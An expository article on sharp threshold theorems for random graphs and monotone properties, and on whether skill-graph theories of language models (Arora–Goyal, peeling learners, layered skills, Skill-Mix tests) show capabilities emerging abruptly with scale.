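# Do sharp threshold theorems apply to the capabilities of trained neural networks?

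## What does a sharp threshold theorem say, and what does it assume?

Sharp threshold theorems are results in probability theory about large structures made of many pieces, each present or absent by chance. As the chance that each piece is present rises, some properties of the whole go from almost never holding to almost always holding within a narrow range. Physicists call similar behaviour, such as the freezing of water, a phase transition. Mathematicians have studied these abrupt changes since Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi founded the theory of random graphs around 1960. Since the 1990s they have had general theorems that establish them for whole classes of properties at once.

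Researchers have recently applied these theorems outside their original field, to neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called its parameters. Training changes these numbers a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on a body of data. The scale of a training run is its size, measured in parameters, data or computation. Language models trained at larger scale sometimes pass tests that smaller ones failed, and on some tests the ability seems to appear suddenly. Several theories explain this by treating a model's skills as a random graph and the new ability as a property that crosses a threshold.

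Whether the mathematics supports that explanation depends on what the theorems assume. Here, a capability is a task that a network performs above a stated pass mark, so any given network either has it or lacks it. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data. Runs with different seeds are independent draws from the same distribution.

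### Random graphs and their thresholds

A graph is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. The standard random graph, G(n,p), has n nodes, and each of the n(n − 1)/2 possible edges is present with probability p, independently of the others. With 25 nodes there are 300 possible edges, and at p = 1/8 a typical draw contains 37 or 38 of them. The survey *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures* (Perkins, 2024) treats this graph as one case of a more general set-up in which each of N components is on with probability p, independently of the rest. The components are the possible edges in G(n,p), the voters in an election, and the individual flips in a series of coin flips.

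A property is monotone if turning on more components can create it but never destroy it. "At least a third of the flips are heads" is monotone, but "an odd number of flips are heads" is not, because one more head makes an odd number even. Let f(p) be the probability that a monotone property holds. Leaving aside properties that always or never hold, f(p) increases from 0 to 1 as p does, and sharp threshold theorems are about how fast it increases. The critical value of p is where f(p) = 1/2. The threshold window is the range of p over which f(p) rises from a low value to a high one, say from 5% to 95%. For the coin property, the critical value is close to 1/3 and the window's width is of order 1/√N, so with many coins the rise is very steep.

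Béla Bollobás and Andrew Thomason proved a limit on the width of the window for every monotone property. The modern proof takes a few lines, and both Perkins and Krivelevich (2026), in *Percolation on Finite Graphs*, give a version of it. The proof starts from a p at which the property holds with probability 5%. It combines K independent copies of the structure at that p, counting a component as on if it is on in any copy. Each component of the combined structure is then on with probability at most Kp. Because the property is monotone, the combined structure has it whenever any copy does, and so lacks it with probability at most 0.95 to the power K. At K = 59 this is below 5%. The top of the window is therefore at most 59 times its bottom, for any monotone property in a system of any size.

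A factor of 59 is hardly sudden. A threshold is called sharp if its window shrinks relative to the critical value as the system grows, and coarse if the window stays comparable to the critical value however large the system becomes. Kalai and Safra note in *Threshold Phenomena and Influences* that both terms describe a sequence of ever larger systems. Strictly speaking, then, no single graph or network has a sharp threshold.

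Connectivity is the classic example of a sharp threshold. A graph is connected if a path of edges leads from every node to every other. Near the threshold, when a graph isn't connected, the reason is almost always a lone node with no edges. The expected number of lone nodes is n(1 − p)^(n−1). If p = (ln n + c)/n for a fixed c, this expectation tends to e^(−c). The number of lone nodes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual law for counts of rare and nearly independent events, so the probability that there are none tends to exp(−e^(−c)). The probability that the graph is connected has the same limit. It equals 5% at c = −1.10 and 95% at c = 2.97, so the window is about 4/n wide. The critical value is near ln n / n, so the ratio of the window's width to the critical value is about 4/ln n, which goes to zero slowly.

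By contrast, the property of containing a triangle, meaning three nodes all joined to one another, has a coarse threshold. The expected number of triangles is about n³p³/6. At p = c/n this is c³/6, the count is again Poisson in the limit, and the probability of at least one triangle tends to 1 − exp(−c³/6). This probability is 5% at c = 0.68, 50% at c = 1.61 and 95% at c = 2.62. These values of c don't depend on n, so p has to grow almost fourfold to raise the probability from 5% to 95%, however large the graph is. Three edges are enough to make a triangle, and Friedgut, Kahn and Shikhelman (2018), in *Thresholds and expectation-thresholds of monotone properties with small minterms*, proved that a property can never have a sharp threshold if, whenever it holds, the presence of some set of components of bounded size is enough to guarantee it.

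### The theorem of Friedgut and Kalai

Both calculations above depend on knowing exactly what stands in the way of the property. For most properties nobody knows that. Friedgut and Kalai (1996), in *Every monotone graph property has a sharp threshold*, found a way round the difficulty and proved a conjecture of Nathan Linial about all monotone graph properties together. Their theorem has these hypotheses: there are N components, each on with probability p independently of the others; the property is monotone; and the property has transitive symmetry. The conclusion is that the window from 5% to 95% is no wider than C/ln N, where C is a constant that does not depend on the property. (Other percentages give other constants.)

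Transitive symmetry means that for any two components there is a relabelling that carries one to the other and leaves the property unchanged. Graph properties such as connectedness have this symmetry because they don't depend on the names of the nodes, and renaming nodes can move any possible edge to the place of any other. The property "component number 1 is on" is monotone but lacks the symmetry. Its probability is p, so its window is 0.9 wide however many other components there are.

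*Sharp Thresholds for Monotone Non Boolean Functions and Social Choice Theory* (Kalai and Mossel, 2017) uses an older result, Condorcet's jury theorem, to give a first intuition. Suppose each of N voters independently picks the better of two candidates with a probability slightly above one half. A large enough electorate deciding by majority then almost certainly picks the better candidate. With 10,001 voters, each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. For simple majority, this follows from the law of large numbers. Friedgut and Kalai's theorem extends the conclusion to every monotone voting rule that treats the two candidates alike and has transitive symmetry among the voters, including elaborate rules in which committees elect other committees.

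### How the proof works

The strategy is to show that f(p) is steep wherever it is not already close to 0 or 1, mainly by studying the influence of each component. A component's influence is the probability that the other components take values that leave it to decide whether the property holds. In a majority vote with p = 1/2, a voter's influence is the chance that the others split evenly, which is roughly 0.8/√N.

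Grigory Margulis and Lucio Russo independently found the formula that ties influence to slope:

f′(p) = Inf(1) + Inf(2) + … + Inf(N)

The slope is the sum of the influences. Friedgut and colleagues give a short derivation, which they describe as folklore. Let each component i have its own probability pᵢ of being on. The property holds either because the other components suffice without i, which has some probability a, or because i decides whether it holds and is on, which has probability pᵢb, where b is the influence of i. The total is a + pᵢb, and its rate of change in pᵢ is b. When all N probabilities rise together, the chain rule gives the slope as the sum of these N rates.

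This step uses both independence and monotonicity. Because the components are independent, a and b do not change when pᵢ does. If the components were linked, raising the chance of one would shift the others, and the formula would need more terms. Monotonicity ensures that turning i on never destroys the property. Without it, each term becomes the chance that turning i on creates the property minus the chance that it destroys it, and these chances can cancel. Having an odd number of heads is an extreme case. Every flip decides the outcome, so every influence is 1 and the influences add up to N, yet the slope at p = 1/2 is zero.

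Symmetry makes the influences equal. For any components i and j, some relabelling that carries i to j changes neither the property nor the probabilities, since all components share the same p. So i and j have the same influence, and the sum of the influences is N times that common value. The proof must still rule out a common value as small as 1/N, which would make the slope about 1 and the threshold gentle.

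Michel Talagrand's inequality of 1994 rules it out. The variance of the outcome is f(p)(1 − f(p)), which is largest when the property is a toss-up and vanishes when the property is nearly certain or nearly impossible. In the form that Duminil-Copin (2018), in *Sharp threshold phenomena in statistical physics*, uses, the inequality reads:

variance ≤ c × ln(1/(p(1 − p))) × the sum over all components of Inf(i) / ln(1/Inf(i))

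Here c is a fixed constant. A small influence is divided by a large logarithm, so its term contributes little to the right-hand side. If every influence is small and the outcome is still uncertain, the total influence must therefore be large. The total can be as low as 1 when a property depends on a single component, but it must be higher when the property depends a little on each of very many components.

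For equal influences there are two cases to check. Either the common influence is at least ln N / N, and then the sum is at least ln N. Or it is smaller, and then each logarithm in the inequality is at least ln N − ln ln N, which forces the sum to be at least a constant times ln N times the variance. In both cases, with a suitable constant c:

f′(p) ≥ c × ln N × f(p)(1 − f(p))

The proofs also rely on independence. Duminil-Copin's proof of Talagrand's inequality uses an estimate by Aline Bonami and William Beckner for functions of independent coin flips. Rossignol (2005), in *Threshold for monotone symmetric properties through a logarithmic Sobolev inequality*, replaced that estimate with a different inequality and obtained a better constant, but the new inequality also concerns independent components.

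Dividing both sides by f(p)(1 − f(p)) turns the left side into the slope of the log-odds, ln(f/(1 − f)), so the log-odds climb at a rate of at least c ln N per unit of p. For f to rise from 5% to 95%, the log-odds have to climb from −2.94 to 2.94, so the window is at most 5.9/(c ln N) wide. Because this bound depends on N only through ln N, halving it requires squaring the number of components.

That is a weak guarantee, but Kalai and Mossel note that 1/ln N is the best possible rate for symmetric monotone properties as a class. More symmetry can give a tighter bound. For properties of graphs on n nodes, Jean Bourgain and Kalai brought it close to 1/(ln n)², as Kalai and Safra recount. Individual properties can have much narrower windows than these bounds guarantee. Majority, for example, has a window of order 1/√N. Perkins observes that mathematicians have no general principle for the width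 of a window beyond telling sharp from coarse, and that finding the width usually takes a nearly complete understanding of the particular property.

### Why sparse graphs need a relative measure

The title of Friedgut and Kalai's paper, taken literally, contradicts the triangle example, because containing a triangle is a monotone graph property with a coarse threshold.

The conflict is only over the definition of "sharp". In that title, it means that the width of the window goes to zero in absolute terms. The triangle window meets this definition because it is about 2/n wide, but the critical value is itself about 1.6/n and shrinks just as fast. When the critical value tends to zero, the absolute statement adds almost nothing, because Bollobás and Thomason's factor of 59 already implies that the window does too. Friedgut and colleagues call the critical p "the correct yardstick" for the window,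 and the definitions of sharp and coarse used here follow theirs.

Tracking how the slope depends on p partly repairs the 1996 argument. Rossignol writes out this dependence, and for small p the bound on the window is a constant times p ln(1/p) / ln N. Dividing by p bounds the relative width by a constant times ln(1/p) / ln N. This bound shrinks to zero only if ln(1/p) is small compared with ln N, which means the critical p must fall more slowly than any power of the system's size. *Between the Semi-Random Process and G(n,p)* (2026) gives the same condition in its account of the theorem. If the critical p is near 1/n or ln n / n, then ln(1/p) is about ln n. Since N is close to n²/2, ln N is about twice that, and the ratio stays near one half. The method therefore cannot distinguish connectivity from triangles in graphs this sparse, and Bal (2013), in *On Sharp Thresholds of Monotone Properties*,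 points out that many thresholds fall in this range.

In 1999, Ehud Friedgut addressed the sparse range in *Sharp Thresholds of Graph Properties, and the k-sat Problem*. He proved that if the slope is small by the relative measure, the property is nearly the same as containing at least one graph from some list of graphs of bounded size. If no such list comes close to the property, the threshold is sharp. It follows that a coarse threshold can occur only where the critical p is a rational power of n, such as 1/n. The critical value for connectivity, ln n / n, is not of that form, so we can conclude, without computing the window, that connectivity has a sharp threshold.

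This kind of reasoning can show that a transition is abrupt without locating it precisely. Perkins gives the example of a Latin square, an n × n grid filled with n symbols so that none repeats in a row or column. Suppose each cell permits each symbol independently with probability p. The critical value is the p at which a permitted Latin square becomes likely to exist. Ashwin Sah, Mehtaab Sawhney and Michael Simkin located it only up to factors smaller than any power of n, but Friedgut's theorem already implied that the threshold was sharp. Other mathematicians later found its order of magnitude, ln n / n.

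Friedgut's proof relied on the symmetries of graphs, but he conjectured that they were not essential. An appendix by Bourgain to the same paper proved a weaker result without them. The full conjecture remained unproved until September 2026, when Liu and Meng (2026) proved it in *Bounded Relative Boundary Implies Narrow DNF Approximation*. Two months later, in *On the Proof of Friedgut's DNF Conjecture*, Filmus and Minzer (2026) published a more streamlined proof with the best possible bound, which ChatGPT 6 had found at their prompting, and extended the result to properties that are not monotone. So if a monotone property of independent components has a small relative slope, whether or not the property is symmetric, it nearly coincides with the presence of at least one set from some collection of small sets of components.

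### What "sudden" can mean

All of these theorems are about a probability, which describes many random draws rather than one. In a construction Perkins presents, each possible edge gets its own random number between 0 and 1 and appears when p rises past that number. As p goes from 0 to 1, a single graph grows edge by edge from empty to complete. In any one such history, a monotone property switches on at one definite edge and stays on, whether the property is containing a triangle or being connected. The function f(p) is the share of histories in which the property has switched on by p.

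A threshold is sharp when the switching point varies little across histories. The first triangle always appears abruptly, with the addition of a single edge, though one history may need four times the density of another to get there. Connectivity also appears with a single edge, but at nearly the same density across histories when the graph is large. For neural networks, with seeds in place of histories, a sharp threshold would mean that runs with different seeds acquire a capability at nearly the same scale. One run suddenly gaining an ability is no evidence of this, since a single history also switches abruptly when the threshold is coarse.

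People also call a change sudden when a measured quantity jumps. Physicists use the term order parameter for a quantity that distinguishes one phase from another, and it can change continuously even when the probability of an event jumps. This happens with the giant component of a random graph, a connected cluster that contains a fixed share of all nodes. Duminil-Copin reports Erdős and Rényi's finding that the appearance of a cluster much larger than ln n nodes, though still a vanishing share of the whole, has a sharp threshold at p = 1/n. The probability of that event jumps there, but the share of nodes in the largest cluster grows continuously. Suppose p = c/n and s is that share. A node stays outside the giant component only if none of its neighbours is inside, and the number of neighbours follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of about c, so 1 − s = e^(−cs). For c up to 1, the only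 solution is s = 0. Above 1, the share rises smoothly from zero, reaching 18% at c = 1.1 and 80% at c = 2. The density of water, by contrast, jumps by about 9% at the freezing point.

Perkins adds that a phase transition in the strict sense occurs only in an infinite system. It is a point at which some quantity, or one of its derivatives, stops varying smoothly. Finite systems only approximate such points, so a measured curve that bends sharply at one place may reflect an approximate phase transition, or it may simply be steep.

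When people ask whether progress will be sudden, most mean sudden in calendar time. Threshold theorems don't cover this, because they describe how a probability changes with p, and how fast p changes over time is a separate fact. In a random graph of a million nodes, the probability of connectivity rises from 5% to 95% as about two million edges are added. That takes more than five years at a thousand edges a day and two seconds at a million edges a second, but the threshold is the same in both cases. Even a coarse threshold can be crossed in an afternoon if p rises fast enough. For a neural network, nobody sets p directly. A developer chooses the scale of a training run, and some further law has to connect scale to the share of pieces that the network learns.

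### What follows when an assumption fails

Independence, monotonicity, symmetry and large size are together sufficient, but not necessary, for a narrow window in the absolute sense of the 1996 theorem. If all four hold and the window is wide, there is a mistake in the reasoning. The theorem doesn't apply when any of them fails, though the window may still be narrow for other reasons.

Symmetry is the easiest assumption to drop. The proof uses it only to keep any component from having an outsized influence, and other conditions do that too. Russo showed that uniformly small influences are enough if the critical value stays away from 0 and 1. According to *Hypercontractivity for global functions and sharp thresholds* (2019), a property of a sparse system has a sharp threshold when fixing the state of a few components never changes the property's probability by much. Duminil-Copin describes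 another way to avoid assuming symmetry, due to Ryan O'Donnell, Michael Saks, Oded Schramm and Rocco Servedio, which uses algorithms. If some procedure can determine whether the property holds by inspecting components one at a time, and no component has more than a small chance δ of being inspected, then the slope is at least the variance divided by δp(1 − p).

Sharp thresholds also don't always require monotonicity. The property "between one third and two thirds of the flips are heads" is not monotone, but with many coins its probability jumps from near 0 to near 1 as p passes 1/3, then drops just as sharply as p passes 2/3.

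Independence is the most delicate of the four assumptions, because without it the change can be either gradual or abrupt. Suppose that all N components copy a single shared coin, so that they are all on with probability p and otherwise all off. Each component is still on with probability p, and the components are still symmetric, but every monotone property that holds when all are on and fails when all are off now has probability exactly p. The change therefore does not sharpen as N grows. If all the components instead turn on together when some outside dial passes its midpoint, they are again dependent, but the change is instantaneous. Duminil-Copin extends the theory to what he calls monotonic measures, a class of distributions in which components may depend on one another so long as turning one on never makes another less likely to be on. Kalai and Safra list distributions without independence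 among the topics that need further research. Knowing that a network's skills depend on one another therefore tells us very little about how abruptly its capabilities appear, unless we also know the form of the dependence.

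## How have the skills of language models been described as random graphs?

To apply a threshold theorem to a language model, one must first decide what the components are and what random process turns them on. The best-known attempts start from a skill graph, which has pieces of text on one side and skills on the other. An edge joins a text to a skill if understanding the text requires that skill. Understanding a newspaper column, for example, might require detecting irony, working out what a pronoun refers to, and knowing some tax law. Nobody has a full list of such skills, so the theories treat the graph as random and work out what is true of almost every graph of that kind.

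Arora and Goyal (2023) introduced this form of the skill graph in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*. Two later groups kept the graph but changed the account of how a model learns, and they reached different conclusions about whether abilities appear suddenly.

### Random texts and arbitrary errors

Arora and Goyal do not model training at all. They start from a scaling law, an empirical formula for how a model's loss falls as its scale grows. (The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next word.) For the language model Chinchilla and its relatives, the law is:

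loss = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. The constant 1.61 reflects the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove. The other two terms make up the excess loss.

The theory treats excess loss as a measure of misunderstanding. In Terry Winograd's classic example, councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Human readers know that "they" means the councilmen, so a model that assigns equal probability to the two groups has a loss of log 2 on the question of who feared violence, all of it excess. Arora and Goyal assume that every text comes with multiple-choice questions of this sort, and that a model's average loss on them closely tracks its excess loss.

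Understanding a text requires all of its k skills, which are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. There are many more texts than skills. A model's competence on a skill is its success rate on the texts that require that skill.

Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of texts. The mistake rate for a typical skill could differ from 10%, because the mistakes depend on what the model learned in training and might cluster on texts that share certain skills. Arora and Goyal therefore let the mistakes fall on any set of texts, even one that an adversary has chosen to do the most harm. They show that no such set can badly affect many skills.

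Let θ be the share of texts with mistakes, α a share of the skills, and β a factor greater than 1 with αβ < 1. Let H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x), the binary entropy function. Their Theorem 8 has the condition:

H(θ) + kθ × [H(βα) − βα log(1/α) − (1 − βα) log(1/(1 − α))] < 0

If this holds, then in almost every skill graph, no matter which texts contain the mistakes, at least a fraction 1 − α of the skills have mistakes in at most a fraction βθ of their texts.

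The proof is a counting argument. If the quantity in square brackets is written as −d, the condition becomes H(θ) < kθd. Suppose there are T texts, and consider one set of faulty texts and one set containing a share α of the skills. The faulty texts have kθT edges, and about a share α of these should end in the chosen skills. The probability that a share βα or more end there is about 2^(−kθdT). There are about 2^(H(θ)T) ways to choose the faulty texts. The number of ways to choose the skills hardly matters, because texts far outnumber skills. When the condition holds, the probability shrinks faster than the number of choices grows as T increases, so almost surely no set of faulty texts has that large a share of its edges ending in any such set of skills.

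The error rate that the inequality guarantees for skills roughly halves each time the model's error rate on texts halves. If each text needs k = 8 skills and the model makes mistakes on 20% of texts, the guaranteed error rate for the best 80% of skills is at most 56%. This bound falls to 31% when the model makes mistakes on 10% of texts, and to 16% when it makes mistakes on 5%. The bound is also lower for texts that use more skills. With mistakes on 10% of texts, moving from 8 skills per text to 16 lowers it from 31% to 24%. Arora and Goyal take this as a reason to expect that complex text teaches skills more effectively than simple text.

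Corollary 13 extends the result to combinations of skills. If scaling up a model lowers its excess loss from δ to δ/k′, the larger model has the same guarantee for combinations of k′ skills as the smaller one has for single skills. The proof joins texts in groups of k′. Each joined text uses k × k′ skills, which can be read as k combinations of k′ skills each. A joined text counts as faulty if the model errs anywhere in it, so the share of faulty texts can be up to k′ times as high as before. The drop in loss cancels this increase, so the first theorem applies with combinations in place of single skills.

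Under the scaling law, making both N and D ten times larger divides the two excess terms by 2.2 and 1.9, so the excess loss roughly halves. A model that handled single skills well should then handle pairs after one tenfold scale-up, combinations of four after two scale-ups, and combinations of eight after three. The size of the combination grows roughly as the 0.3 power of scale, up to the number of skills that a text uses, and a power law of this kind has no critical point.

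Arora and Goyal illustrate the consequences with 10,000 skills and a model that is good at single skills after training on 10 billion tokens. A larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens should be good at most combinations of eight skills. There are about 10^32 such combinations, far more than any training text could contain, so the model must be combining skills in ways it has never seen. In a talk that year, *Emergence of Complex Skills in LLMs*, Arora (2023) gave as the main result that the number of skills a model can combine doubles with every tenfold scale-up.

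Although this theory uses random graphs, it contains no threshold of the kind that the theorems describe. Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* (2024) introduced it to the public through sudden transitions in random graphs, such as the abrupt disappearance of isolated nodes, but the proof does not rely on any such transition. The theory treats the skills each text needs as random, only to limit how far the model's mistakes can be concentrated in texts that need particular skills. It does not give each skill a probability of being switched on. The closest it comes to an onset is that the analysis is informative only once θ is below 1, which Arora and Goyal relate to the first signs of improvement on tests. They write that "slow emergence" is the more correct term, since performance on most tasks improves gradually, even where a plot against the logarithm of scale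 makes the change look quick.

Given its assumptions, the theory shows that a smooth fall in loss is enough to produce steady growth in the ability to combine skills. The results are lower bounds, so the real gains could be larger or more abrupt, but a sudden jump would need some further mechanism.

### Learning by peeling

Liao, Chang and Hong (2024) propose such a mechanism in *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners*. Their simplest learner can learn a skill from a text only if it already knows every other skill the text needs. Suppose one text needs only skill A, another needs A and B, and a third needs C and D. In the first round, the learner learns A from the first text. B is then the only unknown skill in the second text, so the learner learns it in the next round. The third text has two unknown skills, so the learner never learns C or D unless another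 text teaches it one of them. This process is called peeling, and engineers also use it to recover missing symbols in damaged messages, where a check equation with only one missing symbol determines that symbol.

Two assumptions make the skill graph random. Under A1, the number of skills in each text follows a Poisson distribution with mean c, independently of the other texts. Under A2, each of these skills is drawn independently and uniformly from the full list, so every skill is equally common. If R is the number of training texts divided by the number of skills, each skill appears in cR texts on average.

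To find out how far the peeling gets in a very large graph, pick a random edge. Let q be the probability that the learner still lacks the skill at one end. Let p be the probability that the text at the other end cannot teach this skill, because the learner lacks another skill in it too. (This p has nothing to do with the edge probability in G(n,p).) The number of other unknown skills in the text is Poisson with mean cq, so p = 1 − e^(−cq). The skill appears in a Poisson number of other texts, with mean cR, and each can teach it with probability 1 − p. Hence q = e^(−cR(1−p)). Substituting the second equation into the first gives:

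p = 1 − exp(−c·exp(−cR(1−p)))

The learner fails to understand a new text if it lacks any of the text's skills. This also happens with probability 1 − e^(−cq), so p is also the test error. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly, starting from p = 1, tracks the peeling round by round.

With c = 5 and R = 2.4, each skill appears in 12 texts on average, but only 3.4% of texts contain exactly one skill. The first round teaches the learner about 8% of the skills. These make a few more texts useful, but the process stalls with 18% of skills learned and a test error of 98%. With 4% more text (R = 2.5), the process just avoids stalling. The error is still 97% after about 30 rounds, but then each new skill makes enough texts useful to teach several others, and the error falls to 0.002% within ten more rounds. The learner now knows all but about four skills in a million, and nearly all of the missing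 ones appear in no training text.

The share of texts that the learner understands, which is an order parameter, jumps at the critical value R = 2.46, whereas a giant component grows continuously.

This jump depends on how many skills a text uses. Write w for −ln(1 − p), and solve the equation for R:

cR = e^w × ln(c/w)

If c is at most e, about 2.72, each value of R corresponds to exactly one error rate, and the error declines smoothly as R grows. With c = 2, for example, it is 57% at R = 1 and 4% at R = 2. If c is larger than e, some values of R correspond to more than one error rate, and the error has to jump at a critical R. It drops from 80% to 26% at R = 1.04 when c = 3, and from 94% to about 1% at R = 1.47 when c = 4. These critical values agree with the thresholds that Liao and colleagues read off their plots, roughly 1 for c = 3 and 1.5 for c = 4. Their threshold for c = 5 is roughly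 2.5. Whether learning is sudden in this model therefore depends on whether typical texts require more than about three skills, and there is no agreed way to count them.

The threshold's location also depends on the learner. Liao and colleagues consider a learner that can learn from a text with up to two unknown skills. Its error still drops abruptly, but for c = 5 the threshold is near R = 0.6, so it needs about a quarter as much text.

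By construction, the peeling model comes close to meeting the assumptions of the sharp threshold theorems. The texts are drawn independently, adding a text never removes a learned skill, and the skills are interchangeable. However, the skills are not learned independently. Learning one helps the model learn others, and this cascade produces the jump. The calculation with a single c and equally common skills is the simplest case, and skills that differ in frequency can behave differently.

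Liao and colleagues build a graph of the skills learned in training, joining two skills if they appear in the same text, and ask when the graph has a giant component. They regard a giant component as a condition for using some skills to predict others. With c = 5, it appears at the same R as the drop in error. With c = 1, the learner picks up isolated skills easily and its error declines smoothly, but the giant component appears only at about R = 1.5. A capability that needs connected skills could therefore have a threshold even when the error rate has none. This part of the analysis assumes that the learner acquires skills independently, and the formula visibly differed from the results of simulations with 20,000 nodes for c = 1 and c = 2.

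They also work out two extensions. In the first, specialised skills require basic ones, as when a company trains a general model further on medical texts. With three skills per text at both stages, the ratio must be above 1 for the basic texts and, separately, for the specialised ones. No amount of specialised text makes up for missing the basic threshold. In the second extension, texts mix skills from several subjects. Progress in each subject lets the learner use more texts to learn the others, so the subjects share one threshold and abilities in all of them emerge at the same time.

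Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their learner differs from a real one. It either has a skill or lacks it, while a trained network can have part of a skill. It is also unclear how a network acquires a skill from a text through gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts its parameters. The theory ignores the order of skills within a text, and it covers the amount of training text but not the number of parameters. They ran no experiment on a language model, though they suggest that a small artificial language with known skills would make one possible.

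### Skills in layers

Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, criticise both earlier accounts. Arora and Goyal define emergence as growth in the largest combination of skills that a model handles at a fixed error rate, and Nayak and Varshney point out that this definition involves no phase transition. The peeling model has one, but that transition depends on the ratio of texts to skills. People usually call an ability emergent when small models lack it and large models have it, so Nayak and Varshney look for a transition in model size.

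In this theory, a model learns concepts from texts by the same peeling process and builds skills out of those concepts. The number of concepts a model can hold is proportional to its number of parameters. Skills come in layers, from basic to advanced. A model has a skill if it has learned at least one concept that supports the skill and has all the skill's prerequisites in the layer below.

Within each layer, Nayak and Varshney draw a second graph. They link two skills if the training texts connect them often enough, through enough different pairs of concepts, and if the model has the prerequisites of both. More advanced layers require more pairs. They also assume that combining skills is transitive, so a model that has seen A combined with B, and B with C, can combine A with C. The model can then do a task that needs several skills from one layer if paths of links connect those skills.

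One approach treats each layer as a random graph G(n,p) whose n nodes are the skills, so a giant component appears once p passes 1/n. If this component contains a share s of the skills and a task needs m of them, the probability that all m lie in the component is s^m, which gives a lower bound on the language model's accuracy.

As p increases, s grows continuously, but in Nayak and Varshney's plot against model size, accuracy on a task from a single layer rises like a step. Their example has 1,000 skills in a layer, which makes the critical link probability 0.1%. The giant component contains 80% of the skills at a link probability of 0.2%, and 99% at 0.5%. For a task that needs seven skills, the bound on accuracy is zero at 0.1%, about 20% at 0.2% and 95% at 0.5%. As models grow, a layer's link probability can climb from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so it passes through these small values quickly.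 Prerequisites make the step steeper, because the links in each layer depend on the giant component in the layer below.

Nayak and Varshney also derive a rule that the earlier theories assumed. For a fixed budget of computation, a model learns the most concepts if its developers increase the number of parameters and the amount of text in equal proportion. Under this rule, the ratio of texts to concepts stays the same as the model grows. That ratio has to rise to set off the cascade in the peeling process, so scaling up this way doesn't trigger it. Scaling up does increase the total number of concepts, and with it the number of concept pairs available to link a fixed set of skills. The two theories share a peeling process but locate the sudden change in different places, and a developer who follows the rule would meet only one of the two transitions.

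Most tests draw on several layers, so their accuracy is a weighted average of many steps. Nayak and Varshney compute examples with 100 layers. If the test draws mainly on layers around the middle, the steps combine into one smooth rise. If it draws on three separate clusters of layers, accuracy rises three times, with plateaus in between. Nayak and Varshney conclude that a plateau may signal another jump.

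That conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the mix of layers was chosen by hand, and a weighted average of steps can imitate almost any rising curve. Until someone measures which layers a real test uses, the theory fits a sudden rise, a gradual rise and a series of steps equally well. A plateau might mean that the model can't yet reach the next layer, or that the test has no more layers.

Later work has extended the graphs to what a model does after training. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, describe reasoning as a random search through the skill graph the model has already learned. In their account, letting a model reason for longer can produce an abrupt gain on a task where adding parameters had stopped helping, so scale is only one of the quantities that could move a model across a threshold. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence*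 (2026) states the general idea that a capability appears exactly when a graph of learned regularities percolates, meaning that a large usable component forms.

### Testing how models combine skills

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), including Arora and Goyal, turned the idea of combining random skills into a test in *Skill-Mix*. They listed 101 skills that have a Wikipedia entry or listing, such as metaphor, red herring and self-serving bias, and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing and duelling. The test picks k skills and a topic at random and asks the model for a text of at most k − 1 sentences that illustrates all of the skills. A language model grades the text, awarding a point for each skill and three more for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length. The task is hard for people too, with members of the group needing more than seven minutes on average for a four-skill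 item.

The models tested were from 2023. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the best of three attempts counted. GPT-4 earned full marks on 94% of two-skill items, 68% with three skills, 52% with four, 36% with five and 29% with six. GPT-3.5 earned full marks on 53% with two skills and 20% with three. For LLaMA-2-70B, an open model from Meta, the figures were 28% and 2%.

Yu and colleagues used the results to argue that GPT-4 was not just repeating its training data. On a stricter version of the test, which left out common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the text mentioned by name, GPT-4 earned full marks on 12% of five-skill items and 8% of six-skill items. The group estimated from word counts that a typical training set would contain matching text for at most 7% of the five-skill combinations and about 0.1% of the six-skill ones. This estimate assumes that skills occur independently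 in texts, which the group checked only for pairs of skills.

The results are only a weak test of the doubling rule. The cleanest comparison is among three LLaMA-2 models trained on the same data. With 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, they earned full marks on 5%, 22% and 28% of two-skill items, and their scores collapsed at two, three and three skills respectively. This fits gradual improvement, and *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) describes Skill-Mix as having validated the prediction that the ability to combine skills rises only gradually with model size. But the doubling rule assumes that data grows along with parameters, and here it didn't. Three sizes are also too few to reveal any threshold. The scores also depend on the grader. LLaMA-2-70B's score with three skills was 47% when it graded itself, instead of 2%.

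Zhao and colleagues then showed that a model can get much better at combining skills without getting any larger. They trained LLaMA-2-13B on about 14,000 short texts, written by GPT-4, that each illustrated one, two or three skills. They tested it on skills from categories that its combined examples had never included. The share of three-skill tests on which it earned full marks rose from 4% to 37%. When the extra training used only single-skill texts, the share rose only to 5%, so most of the gain came from seeing skills combined. With four skills it rose from 1% to 9%, although no training text had combined more than three. They conclude that the model had learned combination as a skill in its own right, which they note lies outside Arora and Goyal's theory. The gains are also hard to explain with any theory that ties the ability to scale alone.

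More recent experiments suggest that the difficulty of combining skills depends on more than the number of skills. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) followed models as they learned, through reinforcement learning, to combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Each solution can be drawn as a tree of smaller calculations. The models reused these calculations in tree shapes they had not seen before, but they mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and some lopsided shapes stayed unreliable. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) separates three sources of difficulty: longer chains of steps, switching between skills, and steps that depend on results from much earlier. A skill graph that records only which skills a text needs omits this structure.

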